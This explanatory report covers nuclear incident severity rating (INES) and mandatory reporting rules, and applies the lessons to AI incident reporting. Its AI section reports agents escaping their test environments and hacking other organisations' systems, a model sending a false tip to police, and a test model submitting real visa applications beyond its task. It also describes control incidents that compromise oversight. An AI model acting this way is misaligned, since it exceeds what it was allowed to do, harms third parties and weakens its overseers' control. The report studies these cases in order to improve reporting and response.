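# Incident severity scales and mandatory reporting: nuclear and other safety-critical practice, and its use for AI

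## Why rating, reporting and responding are separate decisions

An incident severity scale is an ordered set of levels, with criteria for assigning an event to one of them. Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell an authority about certain events by a deadline. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and computer network operators have used one or both for decades. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have now put reporting duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

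The best-known severity scale is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts developed it in 1990 at the invitation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, after accidents in the 1980s drew international press coverage. It runs from Level 1 to Level 7, with Level 0 for events without safety significance, and is designed so that each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) lists the 1986 Chernobyl accident at Level 7 and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at Level 5.

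In nuclear safety, how severe an event was, whether the law requires the operator to report it to the government, and what to do right now, such as whether to evacuate, are separate decisions. Different people usually make them, at different times and on different evidence. The severity rating does not determine the other two decisions, as the following invented event illustrates.

### A safety system found disabled

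Suppose that at 6:10 one morning, a technician at an American nuclear plant running at full power finds two valves shut that should be open. They are on the two pipes of a backup system that feeds cooling water to the reactor if the normal supply fails. A maintenance crew closed them the previous afternoon and forgot to reopen them, so for about fifteen hours the backup system could not have delivered any water. The normal supply never failed in that time, a separate system could have cooled the reactor if it had, and nobody received any radiation. Both valves are open again by 6:50.

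The shift supervisor must decide immediately whether this is an emergency. The plant's emergency plan lists the conditions that require the supervisor to declare an emergency class, a category that triggers planned actions. The reactor is intact and cooling normally, and none of the listed conditions is met, so there is no emergency.

The plant still has to report the condition. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant has eight hours to notify the national regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), of any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of a system needed to remove the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. With both pipes closed, the backup system meets that description, so the plant has until about 14:10 to call. It must call even though it has a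 separate cooling system, because the rule exempts the failure of a single component only if redundant equipment in the *same* system was working.

The public rating comes last, and it might not have come at all. The NRC does not require plants to rate events on INES. According to NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, the agency sends the IAEA a rating only for events that are at Level 2 or above or that attract international public interest. Suppose foreign newspapers pick up the story. Some weeks later, a specialist uses the maintenance records and an analysis of the remaining cooling equipment to rate the event at Level 1, officially called an "anomaly".

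Changing one fact can widen the differences between these decisions. If the plant plans a press release about public or staff safety, the deadline for the call drops to four hours, however minor the event. If the normal water supply fails at 6:15, while the valves are still shut, the supervisor may have to declare an emergency within minutes and notify the NRC within an hour of declaring it, but the final rating would still take weeks.

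### The basic terms

The shut valves count as an *incident*, meaning an event in which a system caused harm or failed in a way that matters for safety. They also count as a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some laws and scales define "incident" more narrowly and exclude near misses, which causes much confusion.

A *hazard* is a condition or discovery that could lead to an incident. If the crew's checklist has no line for reopening the valves, it is a hazard at every plant that uses it, including plants where the valves are currently open.

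A *severity rating* is the level given to an event on a severity scale, and it may be provisional at first. A *reporting trigger*, such as the eight-hour provision, is a legal test that, once met, obliges someone to notify an authority by a deadline. An *escalation decision* is a choice, made while an event is under way, about whether to bring in higher authority, more resources or emergency measures. The supervisor made one at 6:10 by deciding not to declare an emergency.

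### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

| | Severity rating | Legal report | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much did the event matter for safety? | Does it meet the legal test? | What must happen now? |
| Who decides | The regulator, often on the operator's proposal | The operator | Staff on duty, then public authorities |
| For whom | The public and the press | The regulator | People in danger |
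| When | Days to months afterwards | Within hours | Within minutes, as events unfold |
| Evidence | Established facts, including what could have happened | First facts, held against the wording of the law | Incomplete readings and forecasts |
| Cost of an error | Lost trust | A regulator left uninformed, or swamped with trivia | Injuries, or needless disruption |

The last row of the table explains most of the others. Regulators can correct a wrong rating, but the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) warns that trust suffers when a provisional rating is later raised or lowered. Raters therefore have good reason to wait for the facts, and the IAEA accepts a wait of up to six months for a final rating.

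A regulator cannot wait like that for a report. The NRC says it needs immediate calls because it may have to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information to answer public concern. An unnecessary call takes up a few people's time, and one of the NRC's stated aims is to cut reports on events of little or no safety significance. But a single needless call is a minor mistake compared with a missed one.

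A threshold that suits one of these decisions is usually a poor one for another, because acting too late and acting unnecessarily have different consequences in each case. A regulator can accept many unnecessary reports to receive one that matters. A town would not accept that many unnecessary evacuations, because people may be harmed on the way, although those who leave too late may already have received a radiation dose. A public severity scale that overrated incidents as often would soon lose its meaning.

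### What INES is not for

In its INES manual, the IAEA tells users that the scale "should not be confused with emergency classification systems" and that nobody should base emergency response actions on it. Its web page *The INES Scale* adds that communicating events and their levels "does not constitute a formal reporting system". Countries use the scale voluntarily, and each decides whether, when and how to publish a rating.

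For practical reasons, an INES rating is not a good basis for deciding whether to evacuate a town. That decision depends on the weather, the number of people nearby and the roads out, and the INES method does not cover all of these. Timing is a worse problem. Cooling may have failed and the fuel may be heating up before anything leaks. In its manual, the IAEA expects a provisional rating at that stage to be based on what has happened so far, so the rating could be low just when the neighbours most need a warning. In its 2014 guidelines, the IAEA instead recommends using the best available judgement of the final outcome. That would probably produce a higher rating, but the rating would be a forecast made without much of the information an evacuation planner needs.

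The IAEA warns against inferring an accident's rating from the response to it. Authorities sometimes take precautions that the actual release did not justify, so a large evacuation does not prove that an accident was severe.

Some countries use INES as a reporting trigger and require a report to the regulator only for events at Level 1 or above. The IAEA objects that Level 0 events can still attract the press, and that the regulator may need to know about them. It lists as good practice that neither reporting requirements nor follow-up actions depend on INES ratings. It also insists that nobody should delay a report to include a rating, which often comes from someone other than the person who makes the first call.

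Incentives are another reason to keep these decisions separate. The IAEA has seen operators use INES ratings as performance indicators, and it observes that the more they do so, the greater the pressure to justify a lower rating. People then spend a lot of time on whether an event was Level 0 or Level 1, even though the message to the public is much the same either way. A legal duty that began at Level 1 would presumably give operators another reason to argue for Level 0.

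Severity still matters to reporting and response. The IAEA wants reporting rules to take account of how severe an event is, and it encourages countries to tell one another about events at Level 2 and above, within 24 hours if possible. But it rules out making a legal duty or a protective measure wait for the severity rating. Some cyber and financial regulators do tie deadlines to a severity grade. Using a single grade is simpler, provided that someone can assign it quickly and honestly.

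### Why the separation matters for AI

California has a reporting trigger for AI incidents in force, New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027, and the EU has its own under the AI Act. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) reviewed a series of breakouts, in which AI agents left the environment their developers had confined them to and broke into other organisations' systems. They concluded that none so far had clearly met the states' reporting triggers.

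Whether an incident was reportable is a poor guide to its severity. For example, agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, California officials said that the event fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The EU's AI Office then judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, and Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report at all. California's position was a legal finding, not a rating of the incident as minor. GovAI proposes widening the reporting triggers to cover near misses. A severity scale would not have that effect, because a high rating obliges nobody to report unless a law attaches a duty to it.

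Companies have also delayed reporting an incident until they finished investigating it. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and, as Fischer and Presta recount, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of completing its internal investigation first. The nuclear rule guards against this delay by requiring the plant with the shut valves to call by the afternoon, even if no one yet knows why the crew forgot them.

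The May 2026 workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, include a warning against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The American nuclear rule largely addresses this reasonable concern by splitting the report into a quick initial call and further notifications as the plant's evaluations produce results.

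The same slides warn that reporting mandates do not substitute for the capability to respond, and a case at Anthropic supports this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have helped during the first two months, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to report or stop.

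Officials and companies describe such events to the public without a common scale, and to some extent without common words. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not an outsider is harmed. A near miss is an event that risked such a loss of control without reaching it. The agencies advise each organisation to set up its own severity scoring and leave "Incident Severity Scores" to future work, so two companies could follow the advice and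 still score the same event differently.

Under the OECD's proposed definitions, set out in *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". In another of the Anthropic cases that Hoefer describes, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form but could not load it. It found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. None were processed. Hoefer considers this much like a control incident as the federal agencies define it. Under the OECD's definitions, it looks like a hazard at most.

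Most severity scales for AI measure harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, for instance, has five levels for each of 13 kinds of harm, and a language model assigns them from published accounts of each incident. The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. The visa applications would probably be rated Negligible in every category, and so would a nuclear plant's shut valves on the same scale. But an event that hurt nobody can reach Level 3 on INES, because raters also consider how much protection was left.

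## How the nuclear event scale rates an event

France and Japan already had their own scales for nuclear events when INES appeared in 1990, and its designers drew on both. They took the earthquake scale as their model for explaining radiation risks to the public. INES at first applied only to nuclear power plants, but later revisions extended it to nearly all civil uses of radiation, including hospital equipment and the transport of radioactive sources. More than 60 countries take part. The 2008 edition of the manual contains the detailed criteria, and the IAEA's 2014 guidelines still refer users to it.

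On INES, only events at Levels 1 to 3 are called incidents, and those at Levels 4 to 7 are called accidents. Each level also has an official name. Level 3 is named "serious incident", which is unrelated to the EU AI Act's use of the same term. In the table, a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays a second. A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, and most people receive two or three a year from natural sources.

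| Level | Official name | Release to the air (TBq of iodine-131 equivalent) | Radiation harm to people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Above about 50,000 | No separate criterion | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | A few tens of acute deaths | Kyshtym, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Several acute deaths | Windscale, 1957 |
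| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds | One acute death | Tokaimura, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | None | A burn or other non-fatal injury | Vandellòs, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | None | A member of the public above 10 mSv, or a worker above the annual limit | Forsmark, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | None | A member of the public above the annual limit | Theft of a moisture gauge |

INES rates events on more than the harm shown in the fourth column, which is why the near misses at Vandellòs in Spain and Forsmark in Sweden are on the scale. A rater first checks that INES applies to the event. If it does, the rater separately assesses the effect on people and the environment, damage to the barriers and controls inside the facility, and defence in depth, meaning the independent layers of protection that keep one failure from causing harm. The rating is the highest of the three results.

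### Events outside the scale

INES applies only to the safety of civil activities. The IAEA excludes military uses, security events and malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation, although the theft of a radioactive source does count. The manual still lists accidents at two sites that made plutonium for bombs among its examples. These are the explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, at Level 6, and the reactor fire at Windscale in Britain, at Level 5.

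The scale also excludes harm to patients from medical procedures, though it covers harm to hospital staff and bystanders. In one of the manual's examples, a technician testing a new radiotherapy machine pointed the beam at the ceiling, unaware that an electrician was working above the ceiling. The electrician probably received between 80 and 100 mSv and had no symptoms, and the event is rated Level 2. The same unintended dose to a patient during treatment would not be rated. In 2008 the IAEA acknowledged that raters needed guidance on patients and promised to provide it later, but the 2014 guidelines still had the exclusion.

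INES does not rate ordinary industrial accidents, such as a worker's fatal fall at a nuclear plant or a leak of toxic gas that is not radioactive. Raters consider only the radiation, even at plants that enrich uranium, where the chemicals are more dangerous. The IAEA considers it inconceivable that a uranium release at such a plant would rate above Level 4.

### Releases and doses

Raters assign the accident levels mainly by how much radioactive material escaped. If they looked only at the doses people received, a successful evacuation would make a bad accident look minor. In another of the IAEA's examples, fuel overheats at a power station and the police evacuate everyone within two kilometres, so nobody receives more than 1 mSv. The plant still releases about 2 TBq of iodine-131 and 1 TBq of caesium-137, along with gases that barely affect the rating, so the event is a Level 4 accident.

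Since some radioactive substances are far more dangerous than others, raters convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. They multiply the amount of caesium-137 released by 40, strontium-90 by 20 and plutonium-239 by 10,000. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a factor of 0.02, and noble gases such as xenon count as zero. In the example, the caesium counts as 40 TBq and the whole release as 42 TBq. The IAEA admits that the choice of iodine-131 was somewhat arbitrary. It was one of the more important substances in a typical reactor release.

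The factors come from a calculation of the dose to an adult by two routes, breathing the substance in and living for 50 years on ground where it has settled:

*total dose = Q × X × (inhalation dose × breathing rate + settling speed × ground dose)*

*Q* is the amount released, and *X* is the exposure at ground level that each becquerel released produces in the air. Both are the same for any two substances being compared, so only the bracket matters. For caesium-137, the inhalation part of the bracket is 1.3 and the ground part is 19.5, in units of a hundred-billionth of a sievert. For iodine-131, they are about 0.24 and 0.27. The totals are 20.8 and 0.51, a ratio of roughly 40. Nearly all of caesium-137's total comes from the ground part, because caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, while iodine-131 takes eight days. The calculation leaves out food, on the assumption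 that the authorities will keep contaminated food off the market.

The IAEA deliberately keeps the thresholds between levels vague because it considers early estimates of a release too rough to justify precise limits. The official definition of Level 7 is a release equivalent to "more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels". The figure of 50,000 terabecquerels appears only in a footnote, as a suggestion to help countries interpret the definitions consistently.

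The ratings of smaller events depend on doses to individuals. The harm in the table's fourth column sets a minimum level, and the number of people affected can raise it. For doses too low to cause visible injury, the level goes up by one if at least 10 people received them and by two if at least 100 did. For example, if 15 members of the public each receive 20 mSv, the event moves from Level 2 to Level 3. If one person receives 20 mSv and the other 14 receive between 1 and 10 mSv, it stays at Level 2.

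Injuries and deaths raise the rating in smaller steps. More than three victims add one level, and more than 30 add two. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, people took apart an abandoned radiotherapy source for scrap and passed round fragments of the glowing blue material inside. Four of them died, and the accident is rated Level 5. The death count includes only acute radiation deaths, not cancers that may appear decades later.

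### Damage inside the facility

The second assessment applies only to facilities whose worst possible release would rate Level 5 or above. It exists because of accidents like Three Mile Island. In the IAEA's account, more than 10 percent of the fuel melted but the containment building held, and the largest dose anyone outside could have received was 0.8 mSv. The release was far below the threshold for Level 4. On defence in depth, the accident could have reached Level 3 at most, which an event in which no fuel melted could also reach.

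Raters assign Level 5 when more than a few percent of a power reactor's fuel melts, whether or not anything escapes from the building, and Level 4 when more than about 0.1 percent of the core's radioactive contents escapes from the fuel. Levels 2 and 3 cover serious spills inside a facility and strong radiation in areas staff can enter without a special permit. The radiation thresholds are 50 mSv an hour for Level 2 and 1,000 mSv an hour for Level 3, and they apply even if nobody was present.

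This is why Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, and Goiânia, which killed four people, have the same rating. The public cannot tell from the rating alone which kind of event occurred, and the IAEA advises officials to state the actual consequences alongside it.

### How a near miss earns a level

The third assessment is about, in the words of an NRC adviser, Cynthia Jones, in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown*, "how close the event was to causing a problem". For most facilities, and for power reactors that are shut down, the rater starts from the worst outcome that was physically possible if every relevant protection had failed. Then the rater counts the independent safety layers that were still working. The IAEA's table gives the level:

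| Safety layers left | Worst outcome: Level 5 to 7 | Worst outcome: Level 3 or 4 | Worst outcome: Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A near miss can be rated no higher than Level 3 because it made an accident more likely without causing one. The maximum is lower for facilities that could never cause a large accident.

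The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a layer. The IAEA expects a layer to fail about once in every hundred times it is needed, and each layer must be independent of the others. Two alarms that work through the same interlock count as one layer, but two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two, unless they share a power supply or some other support. Written procedures can count if staff have enough time to follow them.

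One of the manual's near misses took place at a plant that handles highly radioactive waste set in glass. A container of this waste moved into a shielded cell while the cell's doors were still open after maintenance. A system of keys, interlocks linked to radiation detectors and a programmable controller should each have prevented this, but all three failed. Engineers had modified the access system twice while bringing the plant into service, without properly assessing the effects. The operators soon noticed the open doors and closed them, and nobody received any extra radiation.

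The worst possible outcome was a fatal dose to someone in or near the cell, which would have been a Level 4 accident. One safety layer was left. Nobody could enter the cell without a permit, which required each person to wear an alarm that sounds when radiation is high. The table gives Level 2 for one remaining layer and a worst outcome of Level 4. Level 2 is also the highest rating for a facility of this kind, so the rater could not raise it to account for the botched modifications.

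Time can also serve as a layer. In two further examples, a reactor has been shut down but still needs cooling, and a false signal from pressure sensors closes the valves on the only cooling line. In both, the operators see the alarm, confirm that the signal is false and reopen the valves before the temperature passes its limit. The ratings are nevertheless at opposite ends of the near-miss range, because the operators have much more time in one case than in the other. In the first example, the reactor has been off for a week and its cavity is full of water. The water would take ten hours to reach the temperature limit, long enough to repair the valves or bring in water by other means, so the event is a Level 0. In the second, the reactor has only just shut down. The water would become dangerously hot within about an hour, which leaves no time for repairs if a valve sticks, so the event is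 a Level 3.

For a reactor running at power, the IAEA replaces the count of layers with judgements of how well the weakened safety system could still have done its job and how often the plant should expect the kind of event that would require it. If the system could not have worked at all, but no event required it, the rating is Level 3 where such events are "expected" during the plant's life, Level 2 where they are "possible" and Level 1 where they are "unlikely". Ratings are generally higher if an event did require the system.

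In the invented event with the two shut valves, the plant lost its main water supply, but a separate system could still have cooled the reactor. Operators would normally expect such a loss at some point, so the manual allows a rating of Level 1 or 2. The rater can choose Level 1 if the remaining system had spare capacity. If no other system had been available, the event would have been rated Level 3.

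A rater can also add one level for problems that might weaken several protections at once, such as bad procedures, a poor safety culture or a "common cause" that could disable several pieces of equipment together. The manual has an example that closely matches the Forsmark event of 2006. A fault during a test cut a reactor off from the grid and sent a voltage surge through the plant. The surge disabled two of the four backup power units, so two of the four emergency diesel generators could not connect. Control room staff lost many of their readings and took about 20 minutes to restore the power by hand.

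The reactor had enough cooling throughout, and the plant's rules allowed two of the four power trains to be out of service for a limited time, so the basic rating was Level 1. But investigators found that the surge could easily have knocked out all four units, which had looked independent but were all vulnerable to the same fault. The final rating is therefore Level 2.

### Fukushima in iodine-131 equivalent

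The release criteria had their biggest test after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. The following month, the Japanese regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), estimated that the plant had released 1.3 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of iodine-131 and 6.1 × 10¹⁵ of caesium-137, as World Nuclear News reported in *Fukushima moved to Level 7*. That is 130,000 TBq of iodine and 6,100 TBq of caesium. With the manual's factor for caesium, the calculation is:

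*130,000 + (6,100 × 40) = 130,000 + 244,000 = 374,000 TBq*

The total is about seven and a half times the suggested threshold for Level 7. Caesium made up less than 5 percent of the radioactivity in the estimate but about 65 percent of the iodine equivalent. The iodine alone was more than twice the threshold, though, so the rating did not depend on how the caesium was converted.

A second Japanese body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, estimated the release from measurements of iodine and caesium in the environment. According to METI (2011), the ministry responsible for NISA, its result also corresponded to Level 7. Kyodo News, in *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011), put the two bodies' estimates at 370,000 to 630,000 TBq. The plant's operator, TEPCO, has since estimated that 500,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 10,000 TBq each of caesium-137 and caesium-134 were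 released. Multiplying each figure by its isotope's factor, which is 3 for caesium-134, gives a total of 930,000 TBq. This is two and a half times the lowest estimate, and all the estimates are well inside Level 7.

NISA had earlier rated three reactors at the plant at Level 5 each. NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7* reports that the new rating treated them as a single event. The IAEA's 2014 guidelines have a similar rule for when one cause, such as an earthquake, leads to releases from several facilities on a site. Raters add the releases together, because the total is what matters to the public. They still separately assess the damage inside each reactor and the loss of defence in depth.

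AESJ, Japan's professional society for nuclear energy, explained in its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* that the move to Level 7 reflected only a new estimate. It said that conditions at the plant had not changed in those days and that radiation levels nearby were gradually falling. AESJ was trying to correct many people's belief that the move meant the accident was getting worse.

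### Who decides on the level

Each country, not an international body, assigns INES ratings to its own events. A standing committee of experts advises the IAEA on the rating method, and the IAEA strongly recommends that other governments refrain from "second guessing" a country's rating. Each participating country appoints an INES national officer, who usually reviews ratings before they become final and may settle disagreements.

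Within a country, choosing who rates an event involves a compromise, because the operator usually knows the most about the plant but the public may not trust it during an event. The IAEA lists it as good practice for the operator to propose a rating, preferably through staff who do not run the plant, and for the regulator to agree to every rating, even Levels 0 and 1. For events involving radioactive sources, which many small companies and hospitals use, the regulator does the rating itself. The IAEA also wants only a few people in each organisation to rate events, so that they get enough practice to be consistent.

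When facts are missing, the country can issue a provisional rating or a range. In the first days at Fukushima, the loss of cooling alone justified Level 3 for defence in depth. Nobody yet knew whether the fuel had melted, which could have raised the rating as high as Level 5, or how much radioactive material had escaped, which could have raised it as high as Level 7. Looking back, the IAEA suggests that officials in this position say "at least Level 3", explain what they are trying to find out, and concentrate on telling people how to protect themselves. Once it was clear that fuel had melted, they could have said "at least Level 5". The IAEA recommends giving a final rating only when officials are confident it will not change, probably after the emergency is over.

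The IAEA wants countries to tell one another about events at Level 2 or above and any other event that attracts international public interest. The national officer fills in a form with the rating and the reasons for it. A description then goes on a public IAEA website, but only registered experts can see the technical documents. When an event happens during transport, it can be unclear which country should report it. The IAEA's general guidance is that the country where the event happened is best placed to do so if people have been harmed, and the country that sent the package is best placed if it is lost. Governments use separate official channels to warn one another of an emergency.

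### Objections to the scale

Level 7 is the highest level on INES, so it covers everything above its threshold. The IAEA's figures for Chernobyl are 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 of caesium and 10,000 of strontium-90, which come to about 5.4 million TBq of iodine equivalent. That is more than a hundred times the Level 7 threshold and over 14 times NISA's estimate for Fukushima, although the IAEA reported at the time that NISA itself put Fukushima at roughly 10 percent of Chernobyl. If the scale had continued in tenfold steps, Level 8 would have begun at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then have been rated Level 9, while Fukushima would have stayed at Level 7 by NISA's estimate.

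The IAEA's designers especially wanted to keep lesser accidents clearly apart from Chernobyl. They succeeded with Three Mile Island, which was rated Level 5, but Fukushima was rated Level 7, the same as Chernobyl, and officials had to explain the difference in words. In its model answers for the press, the IAEA accepts that the Level 7 threshold is "well below" both accidents, and adds that the rating reflects the size of the release and not its consequences. This is accurate, but it does not explain why two releases of such different sizes should have the same rating.

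The British geophysicist David Smythe concluded from Fukushima that INES was "not fit for purpose", as Smythe writes in *Nuclear accidents*, and in 2011 proposed a Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale to replace it. Smythe's main complaint is that INES mixes two things that seismologists keep apart. An earthquake's magnitude describes its size at the source, and its intensity describes the shaking at a particular place. INES uses the size of the release for some accidents and the harm to people for others. Smythe's scale uses only the release:

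*M = log₁₀(20 × R)*

*R* is the release to the air outside the facility, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent. A release ten times as large adds exactly one to the magnitude, with no upper limit. The factor of 20 keeps the numbers close to those of INES, so that the suggested thresholds for Levels 5, 6 and 7 fall at magnitudes 4, 5 and 6. Applying the formula to the release figures from the IAEA's manual and from NISA gives:

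| Accident | Release (TBq of iodine-131 equivalent) | INES level | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | 1,300 to 2,300 | 5 | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| Kyshtym | 20,500 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Fukushima | 374,000 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Chernobyl | 5,400,000 | 7 | 8.0 |

This does separate Fukushima from Chernobyl, but the decimal place implies more precision than the data can support. Smythe (2011), in *Appendix*, gives Kyshtym a magnitude of 7.3, using a release of a million TBq from published estimates that range from 74,000 to 1.85 million. The figure of 20,500 TBq comes from an example in the manual that appears to describe the same explosion. The two releases differ by a factor of about 50. The larger would rank Kyshtym above NISA's estimate for Fukushima, and the smaller would rank it far below. An INES level hides this kind of uncertainty, but it does not imply that the release was measured so precisely.

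A magnitude scale also cannot rate near misses. The open doors, the voltage surge at Forsmark and the shut valves caused no release, and the formula gives no value for a release of zero. Three Mile Island would be rated by the small amount that escaped rather than by the melted fuel. Smythe's proposal would work well as an extra number for large releases, but replacing INES with it would discard the levels that regulators use most.

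In *Of disasters and dragon kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette assembled a data set of nuclear incidents and accidents twice the size of the previous best, and analysed three measures of severity: the INES level, Smythe's magnitude and the cost in US dollars. In both the radiation and the cost data they found a "runaway disaster regime", in which a few events, which they call "dragon kings", are so much larger than the rest that they seem to have different origins. If they are right, the open top level of INES is a more serious defect than it looks, because the largest differences in severity are between accidents that INES rates the same.

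Cost is a weaker test of whether the ratings are correct, because none of the INES criteria involves money. An accident that wrecks a reactor and harms nobody can be very expensive, and a radioactive source that kills one person may cost very little, so some mismatch between ratings and costs is inevitable. The mismatch would be an error in the scale only if the public took a rating to be a measure of total damage, though people could easily read the name "accident with wider consequences" that way.

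Statistical work of this kind is also subject to the IAEA's warning that INES is not suitable for comparing the safety of facilities, operators or countries. Countries have different rules about which minor events they publish, and raters do not always agree on the boundary between Level 0 and Level 1. Events at Level 2 and above are so few, and vary so much from year to year, that the totals mean little. These are good reasons not to rank countries by their number of INES events, but they do not answer the objection about Level 7, which concerns the scale's intended use of telling the public how serious a single accident was.

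A near-miss rating will be too low if the plant's safety case, the document that justifies operating it, is too optimistic. To decide whether an event is "expected" or "unlikely", the rater must use the frequency assumed in that document. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a critique of the industry's methods, argues that the probability analysis behind such judgements predicts accidents poorly and underestimates cascading failures.

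In one of the IAEA's examples, inspectors discover that a burst pipe in a plant's turbine building could flood the rooms that house the emergency diesel generators, backup cooling pumps and electrical switchgear, because the doors are not watertight. The rater concludes that the plant could not have relied on its cooling after such a flood. But the safety case treats the pipe failure as unlikely, so the event is rated Level 1, an "anomaly". At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the diesel generators, and once the batteries ran out, the operators had no power even for their instruments.

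## How laws decide which incidents must be reported

The flooding weakness in the turbine building rates only Level 1 on INES, but an American plant would probably have to phone the regulator, the NRC, about it within eight hours. The US rule covers the discovery of a design inadequacy that could have stopped a safety system from working, and it does not exempt causes the plant considers unlikely. The NRC does not require the plant to work out an INES level.

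A law that requires incident reporting has to specify who must report, which events count, and what someone has to know before the deadline starts to run. It also has to set the length of the deadline, who receives the report, how confidential the report is, and the penalty for not reporting. A mistake in one part can make the others ineffective. For example, a 24-hour deadline achieves little if it starts only when a company's lawyers agree that the event qualifies.

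The table compares the US rules for nuclear plants, the international guideline on drug reactions in clinical trials, the EU's aviation regulation and a 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents.

| | US nuclear plants | Clinical trials | EU aviation | Treaty on nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The operator | The company or institution running the trial | Individual staff, then their employer | The government |
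| Which events | A list of events and conditions | Serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused | A list of occurrences | Releases that could matter for safety in another country |
| Clock starts | On discovery | On first knowledge that a case qualifies | On becoming aware | Not specified |
| Deadline | 1, 4 or 8 hours by phone, 60 days in writing | 7 or 15 days | 72 hours for each step | "Forthwith" |
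| Recipient | The NRC | Medicines regulators | An aviation authority | Countries at risk and the IAEA |
| Confidentiality | Mostly public | Patients' identities protected | Reporters' identities protected | The sender may ask for it |
| Penalty for silence | Fines | Set by national law | Set by national law | None |

### Phone calls and written reports from nuclear plants

American nuclear plants report incidents under two main rules. The immediate notification rule, 10 CFR 50.72, covers phone calls to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the *Licensee event report system*, 10 CFR 50.73, covers the written reports that follow. In its training material, the NRC says reporting is meant to help with emergency response and to apply operating experience to how plants are run. The calls mostly serve the first purpose and the written reports the second.

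If a plant declares an emergency class, it must first notify the state or local agencies and then call the NRC, at most an hour after the declaration. For other events, the Code of Federal Regulations sets three deadlines:

- **One hour:** In an emergency, operators may depart from the technical specifications, the binding operating limits in the plant's licence, if protecting the public requires it. They must report that they did so.
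- **Four hours:** This deadline applies when a running reactor trips (shuts down automatically), when operators begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require, or when the emergency cooling system injects water into the reactor in response to a genuine signal. It also covers planned news releases about safety.
- **Eight hours:** This category includes the loss of a safety function, serious degradation of the plant's main safety barriers, and the loss of a large part of the control room's instruments. A plant must also call if it sends a radioactively contaminated person to hospital.

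A less serious event can have a shorter reporting deadline. A plant must call the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within four hours of a reactor trip, even though a trip usually means the protection system worked as it should. It has eight hours to report that its main barriers are seriously degraded, unless the damage also requires it to declare an emergency. A trip is sudden and visible, and the NRC may soon have to answer questions about it.

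Whoever receives an urgent report has to be able to act on it. When the NRC introduced immediate reporting after Three Mile Island, it set up a dedicated telephone line to an operations centre. According to the NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, a duty officer is available there 24 hours a day. During an event, the plant must immediately report any worsening of conditions and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". OpenAI's message about the Medicare breach went to a general public inbox rather than to a recipient who could act on it.

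In practice, the eight hours run from the discovery of an event, although the rule counts them from its "occurrence". By that wording, the deadline for the two shut valves would have passed at about 11 the night before, seven hours before the technician found them. For written reports, NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* starts the 60 days when a technician sees a problem, even if an engineer reviews it days later, so an operator cannot gain time by leaving its evaluation unfinished.

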